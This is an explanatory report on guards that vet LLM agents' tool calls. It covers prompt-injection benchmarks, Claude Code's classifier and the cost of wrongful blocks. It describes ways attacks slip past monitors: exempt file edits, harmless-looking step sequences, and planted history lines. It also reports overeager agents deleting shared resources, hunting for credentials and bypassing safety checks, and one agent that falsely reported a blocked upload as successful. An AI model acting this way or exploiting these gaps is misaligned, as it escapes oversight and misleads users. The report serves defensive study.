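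AgentDyn contains 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. All of them require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from outside material. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. AgentDyn also places attacks more realistically. Its website injections appear only in advertising banners, which outsiders can buy, whereas one of AgentDojo's is in the main text of a harmless person's own website.

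These changes make some defences almost unusable. Xiong and colleagues ran the same defences on both benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Benign utility on AgentDojo | Benign utility on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| Tool Filter | 59.5% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 57.3% | 18.3% |
| CaMeL | 30.3% | 0% |
| SecureGARD | 58.8% | 20.0% |

Tool Filter selects the tools for a task before the agent has read anything, so it discards tools that the agent turns out to need later. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program at the start, so it cannot add steps the agent discovers along the way. DRIFT also starts with a plan but allows some changes to it, which preserves more useful work.

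LogAct's voters do not depend on a plan, and its LLM voter can read the results that make a new step necessary, which should help on AgentDyn. However, the rules came from runs on AgentDojo, where one attack tries to make the agent email a security code to a stranger. A rule that blocked any use of such codes could seem harmless there but would stop an AgentDyn agent from logging in. The LLM voter would then have to correct many more wrongful rejections. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only AgentDojo, so the size of this effect is unknown.

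The closest available evidence comes from StepGuard, which also uses a language model to judge individual actions. Zheng and colleagues report that it lowered utility by an average of 2.8 points across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, almost the same as LogAct's figure. But that average combines a one-point gain on AgentDojo with a 6.6-point loss on AgentDyn, where utility fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, the equivalent of four tasks out of 60. With StepGuard in place, attacks also succeeded more often on AgentDyn (9.3%) than on AgentDojo (1.2%).

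The loss of useful work was even larger on AgentHarm, a benchmark in which the harmful request comes from the user. LogAct's threat model includes such requests, but AgentDojo doesn't test them. StepGuard reduced the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

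## Which unwanted actions can be stopped, and which cannot

A voter can prevent harm only if all of these conditions hold:

- The harm comes from an action. A voter can reject a payment, but it has nothing to reject when the agent gives the user a misleading answer.
- The harness sends that action to the voter before running it. Many harnesses let some kinds of action through without a vote.
- The voter has evidence that separates the action from one the user would permit. Cancelling the user's own job and cancelling a colleague's may take the same command with a different number.

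The AgentDojo experiment mostly met these conditions, because nearly all its attacks needed a tool call and the voters' rules came from runs of the same benchmark. Other kinds of harm are much harder to stop.

### Actions that voters can recognise

Anthropic adapted these cases from its incident log to illustrate what Claude Code's classifier should block:

| Situation | What the agent tried | Why it should not run |
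|---|---|---|
| The user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Delete every remote branch that matched a pattern | The user may have meant only the local copies |
| The user said "cancel my job" | Delete the job with the most similar name | The job could belong to someone else |
| A login failed partway through a task | Search for other credentials | They may be meant for a different task |
| The agent wanted help debugging a script | Publish the script on GitHub's Gist service | The user may consider it confidential |
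| A safety check stopped a software release | Retry with an option that skips the check | The release could damage shared systems |

In each case, the voter can recognise the unwanted action from the command itself or from its poor fit with the request. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so an action does not pass merely because it would help with the task.

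The table describes what Anthropic designed the classifier to stop. The company has since reported actions that the classifier did stop, such as an attempt to shut down processes on two thousand pods. In another case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site (Anthropic does not say how sensitive the report was). On the test sets described earlier, the classifier caught 94% of the data leaks but only 83% of the overeager actions. This is probably because a leak's outside destination often appears in the command, while whether an action is overeager depends on how much the user meant to allow.

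Honest mistakes can be even harder to stop, because the agent's command may look exactly like a correct one. One of the classifier's newer rules helps with part of this problem. It blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier cannot find in the conversation. The agent can try again with the full path written out, which lets the classifier judge the real target. The rule might not have saved the 48,000 files lost in the earlier example, because the agent had mistaken links for real folders and the written path could have looked harmless.

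The tests for prompt injections are larger, but the newest models leave few successful attacks for voters to block. In the July 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running with the classifier and its input filter, and fewer than one in a thousand succeeded without them. The difference was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access to the system and 5.83% succeeded when it used its reviewing agent. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox that Codex combines with the reviewer. Anthropic, which commissioned the tests, notes that OpenAI had just released a newer version of the reviewer.

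StepGuard's AgentHarm result suggests that voters can stop many harmful requests from users, but with a large loss of useful work. A voter that checks only whether an action matches the user's wishes would approve a harmful request, so it also needs rules that the user cannot override, such as Claude Code's rule against leaking data. Even then, users can switch to another mode or run the command themselves, unless their employer has restricted their access in some other way.

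A model pursuing its own goal is the least tested case. The classifier could still block an action that broke a rule, even if the model hid its reasons for proposing it. But it would miss an ordinary-looking action whose purpose was revealed only in the model's reasoning, because the harness removes that reasoning before the vote. Anthropic therefore sees monitoring a model's reasoning as complementary to judging its actions.

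### Harm without an action

The 1.4% of attacks that still succeeded in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment worked through the agent's reply alone. For example, planted text can make an agent recommend a particular hotel. Similarly, an assistant that cannot make payments could tell its user that the electricity company has a new account number, and the user could then send the money to an attacker.

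A developer could add a check on replies, but it would need different evidence. A voter can judge a payment by comparing the recipient with the user's request, but a check on a hotel recommendation would need information about whether the hotel is any good, or at least whether the recommendation came from planted text.

Claude Code checks some text that passes between agents. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier reviews the second agent's actions and final report before the first agent reads the report. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness still delivers the report, with a warning attached (Anthropic). Delivering the report preserves useful work, but the first agent may ignore the warning.

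An agent can also cause harm by failing to act. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward any security alerts, and a planted instruction causes it to leave one out. A voter that can only block actions cannot make the agent send the missing alert.

Actions that are harmful only because of the text they carry, such as an email to a colleague that contains false medical advice, fall between these cases and ordinary harmful actions. The email reaches the voter, but a rule about recipients and attachments would approve it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules about types of action on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records where much of the harm is misinformation, unsafe advice or breaches of privacy. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is only slightly better than flagging records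 at random. An LLM voter that reads the text has a better chance of catching the harm if it knows enough about the subject.

### Actions that never reach the voter

LogAct's design sends every proposed action to the voters, but commercial products often exempt some actions to save time, as Codex does for those inside its sandbox.

Claude Code first applies the developer's own rules for allowing or denying commands. It then approves most reads, and most edits to files in the project folder, without a vote. Almost everything else goes to the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits because reviewing each one would slow down routine coding, and because developers can inspect and undo them through version control. The exemption doesn't cover some sensitive files, such as the repository's internal data and the scripts that run when a terminal opens.

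A developer's own rules can leave further gaps. While the classifier is in use, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests with "npm test". Commands that match a narrow rule run without being sent to the classifier, and Anthropic warns that such a command may include a destructive option the developer did not anticipate. A setting called *classifyAllShell* closes this gap by sending almost all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

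A single vote can also cover many actions. In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once before it starts. The classifier does not review the individual calls, so it can miss harm that depends on data the program gets while running, as static analysis can.

### AmPermBench

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues tested the exemption for file edits and the classifier's judgement. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests that leave some doubt about what the user has authorised. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files.

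The researchers varied each request in three ways: whether it was explicit ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") or vague ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"), whether it named one target or described a range, and whether it concerned a low-risk system or a shared, high-risk one. For every request, a fixed list specified which targets the agent could change and which it had to leave alone.

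Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked on the requests in isolated environments with simulated command-line tools, and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the list of permitted targets. A human checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe and blocked | Unsafe but allowed | Safe but blocked | Safe and allowed | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
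|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 exempt file edits | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

Claude Code allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The exempt edits made up 36.8% of all actions and included 51 of the 115 unsafe actions it allowed. Most of those 51 occurred when the agent was deleting stored files. When it could not find the expected command, it edited the file that listed the stored objects instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier.

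The 36.8% figure depends heavily on the benchmark's design. The simulated environments kept their live records in the project folder, so removing a line from a file counted as cancelling a job or deleting an object. On many real systems, editing a local list would not cancel anything. The gap matters most where project files control real equipment or services, such as when engineers describe their servers in text files and software makes the servers match. The classifier may still have a chance to stop the change if a separate command applies it, but not if the software picks up the edited file automatically.

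The classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that it did review. The permitted and forbidden targets had similar names, and the classifier receives no tool results, so it often could not have determined who owned a job. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacted to the scale of an action instead of checking whether the user had authorised the target. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. This difference is weak evidence for their explanation, because the confidence intervals overlap and the mix of tasks accounts for part of it.

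The risk level had a clearer effect on legitimate work. On high-risk systems, the false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier flagged more actions of both kinds but was not much better at telling unwanted actions from legitimate ones.

The researchers also ran the same agent with all permission checks switched off. It safely completed 38 of 128 tasks (29.7%) without the checks and 42 (32.8%) with them. With the classifier, the agent safely completed five more service restarts but one fewer deletion of stored files. Each request ran only once in each configuration, so the net gain of four tasks could easily be chance.

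Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with the 17% false-negative rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions. AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic's cases came from employees' ordinary work. The benchmark therefore indicates how the classifier handles unclear permission, but not how often it misses harmful actions in normal use.

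The 70.3% figure may be out of date because Anthropic has changed the product since the test. The classifier now normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists newer rules that closely match the benchmark's tasks. One blocks changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the resource the user named. Another blocks the deletion of certain resources that the agent did not create and the user did not name.

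Anthropic's current documentation still includes the exemption for file edits, and the benchmark's record files would not be among the protected files. A newer rule catches some dangerous edits later, by blocking a commit or upload of code that would leak secrets when it runs. A developer whose project files control live systems can add a rule requiring approval before the agent edits them, or keep them outside the project folder so that edits go to the classifier.

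### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even if every action reaches a voter, a harmful plan can get through because each step may look acceptable on its own. Outside testers have got harmful sequences of actions past deployed voters, including Claude Code's classifier.

Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs of AgentDojo's banking assistant that contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the assistant pays the supplier's account, which appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, a planted email requests a payment to an account that is not in the history. A voter that receives only the final call gets a payment to an account number in both cases, so it needs information about where the number came from to tell the runs apart.

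Claude Code's classifier evaluates several commands on one line as a single action, which helps when the steps arrive together. It also receives the agent's earlier commands but not their results, so it could not make the comparison in the banking example. LogAct's LLM voter could, because it also receives the results. A rule-based voter can do the same if its rules refer to earlier events.

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules with runtime verification, a technique in which a program called a monitor reads a record of events and reports any that break a formal rule. They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic. This language can refer to particular things, such as one payee, and to what happened earlier and how long ago. Their basic rule for deletions reports a violation when

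destructive(*a*) ∧ ¬⧫approved(*a*),

which means that action *a* is destructive and nobody has approved it at any earlier point. Four similar rules cover disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device.

The researchers replayed existing records through the monitor without running any agents. The records included AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and 483 attacks from STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. The five rules flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks and flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of AgentDojo's 123 legitimate runs (29.3%).

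These results show little benefit from using history, because the records contain almost no approvals. An AgentDojo user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action, as a simple keyword list would have. In the banking tasks, they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, because attacks and legitimate tasks both involve moving money.

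By contrast, in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation before changes, the user gave permission before the agent made a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. Rules about approval would therefore have permission to check for in more runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks to test them on.

Two other rules relied on the history. One flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. The other flagged an email only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier contact details, such as a calendar entry.

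| AgentDojo tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Workspace | Any unapproved message or export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Workspace | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule removed almost half of the false alarms in banking and still caught most of the attacks that the broader rule caught. This result comes from a small number of legitimate runs, but the payee rule also reduced false alarms in records from other models, removing 75 across 700 legitimate banking runs. The remaining false alarms are hard to avoid with this kind of rule, because a first payment to a new landlord and a payment to an attacker both go to an unknown account. To tell them apart, the voter would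 need the user's confirmation or some other evidence.

The history can contain an attacker's text. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the records that made the attacker's account or address look like an existing contact. With that line added, the payee rule missed 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and the recipient rule missed 99% of the workspace runs. No language model was involved, so the failure came entirely from how the rules identified a known contact.

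The researchers then changed the rules so that a contact was trusted only if it came from the response to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked in any of the runs, and the rules caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still defeat the rules. LogAct's log would suit this kind of check because it records each committed action and its result.

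Rules can also depend on time. In one of the study's examples, the user's consent to export data lasts 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after consent. The researchers wrote the event records for this example themselves because none of the attack benchmarks recorded times. The example therefore shows that the monitor can apply such a rule, but not how well the rule would work in practice.

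Any check of the conversation history also depends on what the harness keeps. If a Claude Code user says "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to upload code. But the harness does not store that instruction as a rule, so the instruction may be lost when the harness condenses the older parts of a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any boundary that must hold.

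A voter can stop a harmful sequence as late as its last step, as long as it recognises the sequence before that step runs. In the successful AgentDojo attacks, the five general rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and at that call in another 17.7%. A voter using the same rules could in principle have blocked all of these attacks. But the recorded agents never had to respond to a block, and a live agent might have reached the same result another way.

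## What a wrongful block costs a legitimate task

The harm from a wrongful block depends largely on how the live agent responds. The user may lose only a few seconds if the agent finds another acceptable way to do the work, but a single voter error can lose the whole task if the agent gives up.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Suppose a voter wrongly blocks a share *f* of legitimate actions, and a task contains *n* legitimate actions that the voter checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

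1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The table uses the two false-positive rates of Claude Code's classifier, 0.4% for both stages together and 8.5% for the first stage alone.

| Legitimate actions checked | Chance of a wrongful block at 0.4% | Chance of a wrongful block at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 86.5% | Almost 100% |

An error rate that looks negligible for one action therefore interrupts a third of tasks with 100 checks.

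The formula uses the number of checks, so a voter that checks fewer actions can have a higher error rate per check and still interrupt fewer tasks. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewing agent, or about seven in a task of 100 actions. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from inside OpenAI. If all of those requests were legitimate, the false-positive rate would be 0.9%, and a task with seven reviews would have about a 6% chance of a wrongful block.

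Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some kinds of work look riskier than others. Zheng and colleagues examined 307 false positives from their StepGuard voter on sets of labelled examples. In 43.6% of them, the agent was using a sensitive tool harmlessly. In another 25.7%, something suspicious had come up earlier but the agent handled it safely. An agent that makes payments would therefore have many more wrongful blocks than one that summarises documents.

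Suppose one task in ten has a false-positive rate of 4% per check and the other nine have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.4%, but only about 10% of tasks with 100 checks would have a wrongful block, rather than the 33% the formula gives. Almost all of the tasks with the 4% rate would have at least one, and they would average four each. The formula would therefore overstate how many tasks are affected and understate the number of wrongful blocks per affected task.

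A wrongful block sometimes makes a task fail, but not always. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. With the guard EMBGuard, which had a false-positive rate of 26.76%, it completed 45.15%. Giving the guard an image of the scene lowered the false-positive rate to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%.

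Completion would have been 61.87% × (1 − 0.2676), or 45.3%, without the image and 50.7% with it if every false alarm had ended a task and false alarms had been equally likely on tasks the agent would otherwise have completed or failed. The measured figures are almost identical, which suggests that the agent hardly ever recovered from a block.

### How many blocks are correct

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate voter can be wrong in most of its blocks. Suppose a voter catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones. In 100,000 actions, it would produce these blocks:

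| Share of actions that are harmful | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The voter is equally accurate in every row. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, it wrongly blocks almost five legitimate actions for each harmful one it stops.

The 83% catch rate comes from only 52 cases, but this uncertainty has little effect on the share of blocks that are correct. In the middle row, that share would be between 15% and 19% if the true catch rate were between 70% and 91%. The false-positive rate matters much more, since reducing it to 0.1% would raise the share to 45%.

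A voter with these figures can still be worth using. Five wrongful blocks are easy to justify if they each require one extra attempt and the voter prevents the loss of a production database, but hard to justify if they each waste a day's work to protect a scratch file.

### What the agent does after a denial

In Claude Code, the agent receives a denial as the result of its tool call. According to Anthropic, the denial includes the classifier's reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If there is no user interface, it ends the process instead.

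A session would accumulate 20 wrongful denials after an average of about 5,000 checks at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 235 at 8.5%. The limit of three denials in a row may be easier to reach by mistake, because an agent that needs one upload might propose it in three slightly different forms, and the classifier could reject each one for the same reason.

Anthropic reports that a false positive leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds another path, but doesn't say how often. OpenAI gives a rough figure in an illustrative snapshot, in which Codex's reviewer denied seven of 720 actions. The agent continued by a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The snapshot does not separate wrongful denials from correct ones, so the number of legitimate tasks interrupted is unknown. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex finds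 an acceptable solution after more than half of denials inside OpenAI.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared bare denials with denials that included feedback. They wrote rules for retail, airline and telecom agents in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and tested five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks each. After a bare denial, the agent learned only that its call had not run. With feedback, it also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

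| Response to a forbidden call | Calls blocked | Denied actions later carried out properly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | Not applicable | 72.7% |
| Bare denial | 983 | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 68.9% |
| Denial with feedback | 719 | 48 of 526 (9.1%) | 70.9% |

Feedback reduced repeated attempts at blocked actions. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions after bare denials, and 144 for 104 when denials came with feedback. The drop in completed tasks was statistically significant with bare denials. The smaller drop with feedback and the two-point difference between the two kinds of denial could both be due to chance.

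Sankar and colleagues' recovery rates are much lower than OpenAI's, but their measure is narrower. They counted a recovery only if the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the denied action, so an agent that correctly dropped a forbidden refund did not count. Most of the denials were also correct under the benchmark's policy. The closest cases to wrongful blocks were 164 calls stopped only by two rules that the researchers had made stricter than that policy.

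Some denials could come with a suggested correction. The researchers searched for a small change that would make each rejected call permissible, and found one for 88 of the 252 calls whose only problem was a wrong value. In 64 of those 88, the change was to send a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search took a median of two milliseconds, but the researchers ran it after the experiment, so the agents never received the corrections.

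Good feedback cannot help an agent that has no permitted way to complete its task. In a separate test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but gave them no way to get permission to change anything. The agents completed 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. In telecom, where such tasks rarely required a change, the completion rate stayed at about 75%.

Agents also abandon work they could still do. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on a coding agent, and reviewers judged that 55 of 300 runs lost some legitimate work. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up on feasible work after a guardrail fired.

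The wording of a task can affect whether an agent tries again. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) studied agents whose attempt to send an invoice, open a ticket or charge a payment had timed out, leaving the result uncertain. When the attempt had failed, the agents completed the job in only 39 of 576 runs. They completed it in all 576 when they were told that "exactly one" in the task referred to the final result, not the number of attempts, and were also told when to retry. In a follow-up, the clarification about "exactly one" alone was enough in 276 of 288 runs. A denial that leaves an agent unsure whether it may try again could have a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

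The study contains only five denials of live agents' proposals. In each case, the agent tried to repeat an action whose first attempt was still pending when the agent last checked. The denials didn't prevent any useful work because each first attempt succeeded.

Retinraj scores an agent's proposals, the harness's decisions and the final effects separately, which helps distinguish real recoveries from apparent ones. In 12 older runs, a check that the requested invoice existed counted ten successes. In two of those ten, an invoice also went to an unauthorised recipient, so only eight were valid.

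### The price of another route

Even when an agent recovers, the extra work takes time and money. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, with and without the kinds of restrictions companies impose. The strictest setting limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrative privileges. The operating system, rather than a voter, enforced these limits, and the agents encountered them only as ordinary errors. The results therefore show how agents cope with obstacles but don't measure how often voters create them.

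| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21.4% |

Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks of the 12 but had by far the largest increase in cost. Comparing only the number of completed tasks would have missed most of the restrictions' effect on it.

The additional failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions, not early exits. An agent that fails after a long search for another route uses more time and compute than one that stops and asks for help, which is one reason to limit retries.

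Under the restrictions, the benchmark's own solution still worked unchanged for 50 of the 89 tasks. Another 32 needed a different solution, and seven became impossible.

### When blocking helps the agent finish

As Hong and colleagues suggested, a block can raise utility by catching a mistake that would have spoiled the task. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested simple checks on 580 scenarios involving email, calendars, customer service and similar work. The checks looked for invalid values, skipped steps and irrelevant calls. When a check failed, the agent received a correction, such as the name of a missing value, and could try again. If the call still failed after a set number of tries, the harness blocked it and alerted a person.

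The checks recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and the false-positive rate is the share of otherwise successful tasks that the checks cause to fail, its success rate would gain about six percentage points from recovered failures and lose about 0.35 points to wrongful blocks. These checks mainly corrected the agent's use of its tools, so the result may not apply to voters that look for attacks or overeager actions.

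A block can also help by removing a harmful side effect. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that a system passes only if it prevents a forbidden action and completes a permitted one. For example, an agent might have to send a contractor one access code but keep another secret. A voter that blocked every message containing an access code would protect the secret code, but the contractor would never receive the one they were meant to get.

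The score for each pair is

*C* = (1 − *D*)*A*,

where *D* is 1 if the forbidden action runs and *A* is 1 if the permitted action completes. Both are otherwise 0. In the main experiments, a system that judged only the type of information blocked most forbidden uses but never got both halves of a pair right. Linking each permission to a specific item and enforcing it in code raised the success rate to about 99%.

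Zhang and colleagues then adapted 24 scenarios from AgentDojo. One agent passed the attacker's action to another along with the user's task, and the second agent had instructions to attempt both. This arrangement tests the block without relying on a model to fall for the attack. Both runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Outcome | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's action ran | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
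| The final state broke the benchmark's security rule | 24 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| The user's task passed | 9 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| The agent made the exact legitimate call expected | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The rise from 9 to 21 does not mean the agent did more of the user's work. In one scenario, it created the same lunch appointment in both runs, but without the block it also forwarded a private email. A task fails AgentDojo's check if the agent makes unexpected changes, so blocking the email turned a failure into a pass. The number of exact legitimate calls did not change.

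Every scenario contained an attack, so this result is no evidence that blocking improves utility in ordinary sessions. The gain in utility may also depend on the model. In an exploratory run with a Qwen model, the system stopped the attacker's actions but lowered utility.

### A sandbox and a guard on the same tasks

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, compared a sandbox with a guard that checks individual tool calls, which is similar to a voter. Some of the tasks required a coding agent to upload a status report. The sandbox had no network access, while the guard allowed requests to approved destinations. The researchers ran each task twice in every configuration, first with a small set of tasks and then with a larger one:

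| Protection | Ordinary runs completed, small set | Ordinary runs completed, larger set | Attack runs with harm, small set | Attack runs with harm, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 |
| Guard | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 |
| Sandbox | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 |
| Both, with approved uploads sent from outside the sandbox | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 |
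| The same, with a check on the upload's contents | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 |

In the larger set, the sandbox stopped all 12 ordinary runs that needed the network and none of the 12 that did not. The guard stopped no ordinary runs, but it checked only where an upload was going, so an attacker could have the agent add a secret to a report for an approved destination. Checking the contents stopped most of these leaks. The two that remained came from one task, in which the agent sent the secret's value without the label that came before it in the original file.

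Wrongful blocks returned when Singh and Srinivasa then tested a stricter check on contents, which allowed only a few exact messages. The rule stopped both attack runs, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the rule required a line break. After the researchers changed the rule to accept either form, both legitimate uploads succeeded and both attacks still failed. A badly written rule, rather than the decision to check contents, had caused these wrongful blocks.

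After each of the four blocks under the strict rule, the agent did not retry the upload and told the user that it had succeeded. A wrongful block can therefore do more harm than the loss of the task, because a user who believes the report has arrived has no reason to send it another way.

The study used one local model and tasks that the researchers had already explored, so it cannot show that guards generally cause fewer legitimate tasks to fail than sandboxes do. A guard with stricter rules could also have made tasks fail, and a sandbox that allowed one approved address could have let them succeed.

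### Choosing a threshold

If a voter can estimate the probability that an action is harmful, its designer has to choose how high that probability must be before the voter blocks the action. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *C* the cost of a wrongful block and *H* the harm from a missed one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pH*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

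*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose a wrongful block causes a delay that costs £1. If the action could do £1 of damage, the voter should block it only when harm is more likely than not. If it could do £99 of damage, the threshold falls to 1%, and at £99,999 it falls to 0.001%. A voter should therefore use different thresholds for deleting a scratch file and deleting a production database. If the agent recovers better from wrongful blocks, each one costs less, which justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm.

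The same reasoning applies to Claude Code's second stage. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, removing that stage would, by the earlier estimate, stop about 10 more harmful actions but wrongly block about 8,100 more safe ones. That would be worthwhile only if the average harmful action were very roughly 780 times as bad as a wrongful block.

A threshold is useful only if the voter's probabilities are reliable. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asked models to score the risk of an action from 0 to 100 and chose a cut-off by testing on labelled examples. On a collection of 60 tool calls, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model produced these results:

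| Target for misses | 3B model: misses / wrongful blocks | 7B model: misses / wrongful blocks | 32B model: misses / wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 6.9% / 58% | 6.4% / 3% | 3.8% / 4% |
| At most 20% | 11.8% / 15% | 10.0% / 3% | 3.6% / 0% |
| At most 30% | 14.6% / 9% | 11.0% / 3% | 3.8% / 0% |

For the smallest of these models, the wrongful block rate fell from 58% to 15% when the setting was loosened to miss about five more of every hundred harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the stricter setting would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful action were at least about 8,800 times as bad as a wrongful block. The larger models could keep both error rates low, which made choosing a setting much easier.

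A very low target for misses also requires many examples of harm. Ray aimed for at most 5% misses on a set of 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. With so few harmful examples, the method could meet that target only by blocking everything, and it did so for all 23 models tested.

A curve measured on one kind of harm may not apply to another. The guard model Llama-Guard-3 caught 85% of violations in the collection of 60 tool calls and wrongly blocked 9% of safe ones. On the AgentDojo set, it caught only 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' requests. Harmful content and unauthorised actions overlap only partly. The AgentDojo test also omitted the surrounding conversation, without which an instruction to send money can look the same whether it comes from a user or an attacker.

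Ray proves that, for a single decision, no rule can improve on the best curve available from the same information, but extra information can make a better curve possible. In one test, access to the source of an instruction helped only if the model could use it. Models judged 123 pairs of identical actions, with the instruction coming from the user in one version and from a tool result in the other. A 7B model gave the unauthorised tool-result version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while a 3B model did so in 15 and scored the other 108 equally.

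Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from more complete information. When several agents each held part of a protected record, checking the parts separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking them together let through none. With either check, 459 of 480 permitted actions succeeded.

### When a block changes what happens next

The simple threshold assumes that a block does not affect the agent's later behaviour. Ray tested this by running a small Qwen agent on 949 AgentDojo attack cases with two different voters:

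| Voter | Proposed calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7B model, lenient cut-off | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| 3B model, stricter cut-off | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter voter prevented most attacks but reduced completed tasks by more than a quarter. The lenient voter's effects on attacks and useful work were small enough to be due to chance.

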